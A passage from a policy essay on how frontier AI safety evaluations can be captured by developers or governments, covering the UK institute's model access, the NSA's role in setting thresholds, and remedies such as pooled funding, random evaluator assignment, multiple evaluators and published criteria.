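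At least one company, OpenAI, has since given the institute early access. It had not yet released GPT-6.2 Astra when the institute ran the Zero Energy tests reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. This is good evidence that OpenAI has resumed sharing models, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has.

Nothing prevents the White House from making the same request again. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

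There is no public evidence that the institute softened a finding to regain access, and its definitions of harm remain the UK's own even when it can't test a particular model. But its staff now know that Washington can cut off access, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing the US government or American companies. A British law requiring access would help with models sold in the UK, but less with unreleased models on American computers.

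### The NSA's two jobs

In the United States, an agency with its own interests controls the criterion. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes.

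A single agency can apply its own standard more consistently than several agencies could, and the NSA knows a great deal about hacking. But if the director sets the threshold badly, the same office will apply it badly, and its results will seem to confirm the threshold. The NSA also has an interest in the result, because a low threshold gives the government early access to more models, if their developers take part. That interest could push the threshold in the opposite direction from a developer's, which might make the agency a useful counterweight but not a neutral evaluator.

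Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and units of MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, do independent assessments. These centers work for the government under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

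This would protect the assessment from developers much better than from the government. The centers Liu names already work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical error, but they might hesitate to report that the NSA had chosen a threshold to suit itself. An assessor that reported to a different department, or to a congressional committee with security clearance, would check the NSA more effectively.

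Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish its criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. This access is valuable, and without public criteria, officials could give it to political allies or refuse it to critics. The criteria contain no technical secrets about hacking, so there is little reason to hide them.

### Which remedies work against which kind of capture?

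Most of the proposed remedies protect the evaluator, and few do much for the criterion.

| Remedy | Protection for the evaluator | Protection for the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment | Good, if developers don't control the pool | None |
| Random assignment | Good, if developers can't refuse the evaluator | None |
| Several evaluators | Good, if all of them publish | Some, if each can use its own definition |
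| Published criteria | Slight | Good at exposing changes, but can't prevent them |

Under pooled payment, evaluators would no longer be paid directly by the developers they evaluate. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund to which all frontier companies would contribute, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. The Forum could set up such a fund quickly, but it is the developers' own industry group. An evaluator that reported problems at every member company could lose its funding the next year, even if reporting problems at only one might be safe. A compulsory fee, fixed for several years and managed by people whom the companies can't dismiss, would protect evaluators much better.

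Random assignment would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. In the experiment's first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms, while frontier AI has only a few qualified evaluators, and they specialize. A biosecurity team can't replace a team that studies deception. Evaluators would therefore have to be drawn from within each specialty, and some specialties may have only one. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments in complex fields, where auditors need time to learn about a client. Two or three years might suit AI. The law would also have to require companies to cooperate with the evaluator they drew, since they could otherwise refuse.

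Having several evaluators can help or hurt, depending on who sees their reports. Suppose each of three independent evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain danger. The chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent, so anyone who reads every report will very likely learn of the danger. But there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one misses it, and a developer that hired all three could then publish only that evaluator's report. Evaluators should therefore insist on a public record of every assessment that a company commissions, including those it ends early. These figures also assume that the evaluators' errors are independent, which is unlikely if all three fear losing access to the same company.

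Published criteria help most against capture of the definition of harm. If an agency publishes each draft, the companies' comments and its reasons for any change, outsiders can see who asked for a higher threshold and whether the agency had evidence to support it. If an agency has to keep a threshold secret, it could publish a description of the harm the threshold is meant to prevent and let cleared outside reviewers inspect the rest.

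Regulators can test some of these ideas without waiting for a perfect system. For example, the European Commission's AI Office could randomly choose one in five evaluation reports and have a second team repeat the main tests on the same version of the model. It could then publish how often the results differed and in whose favor.
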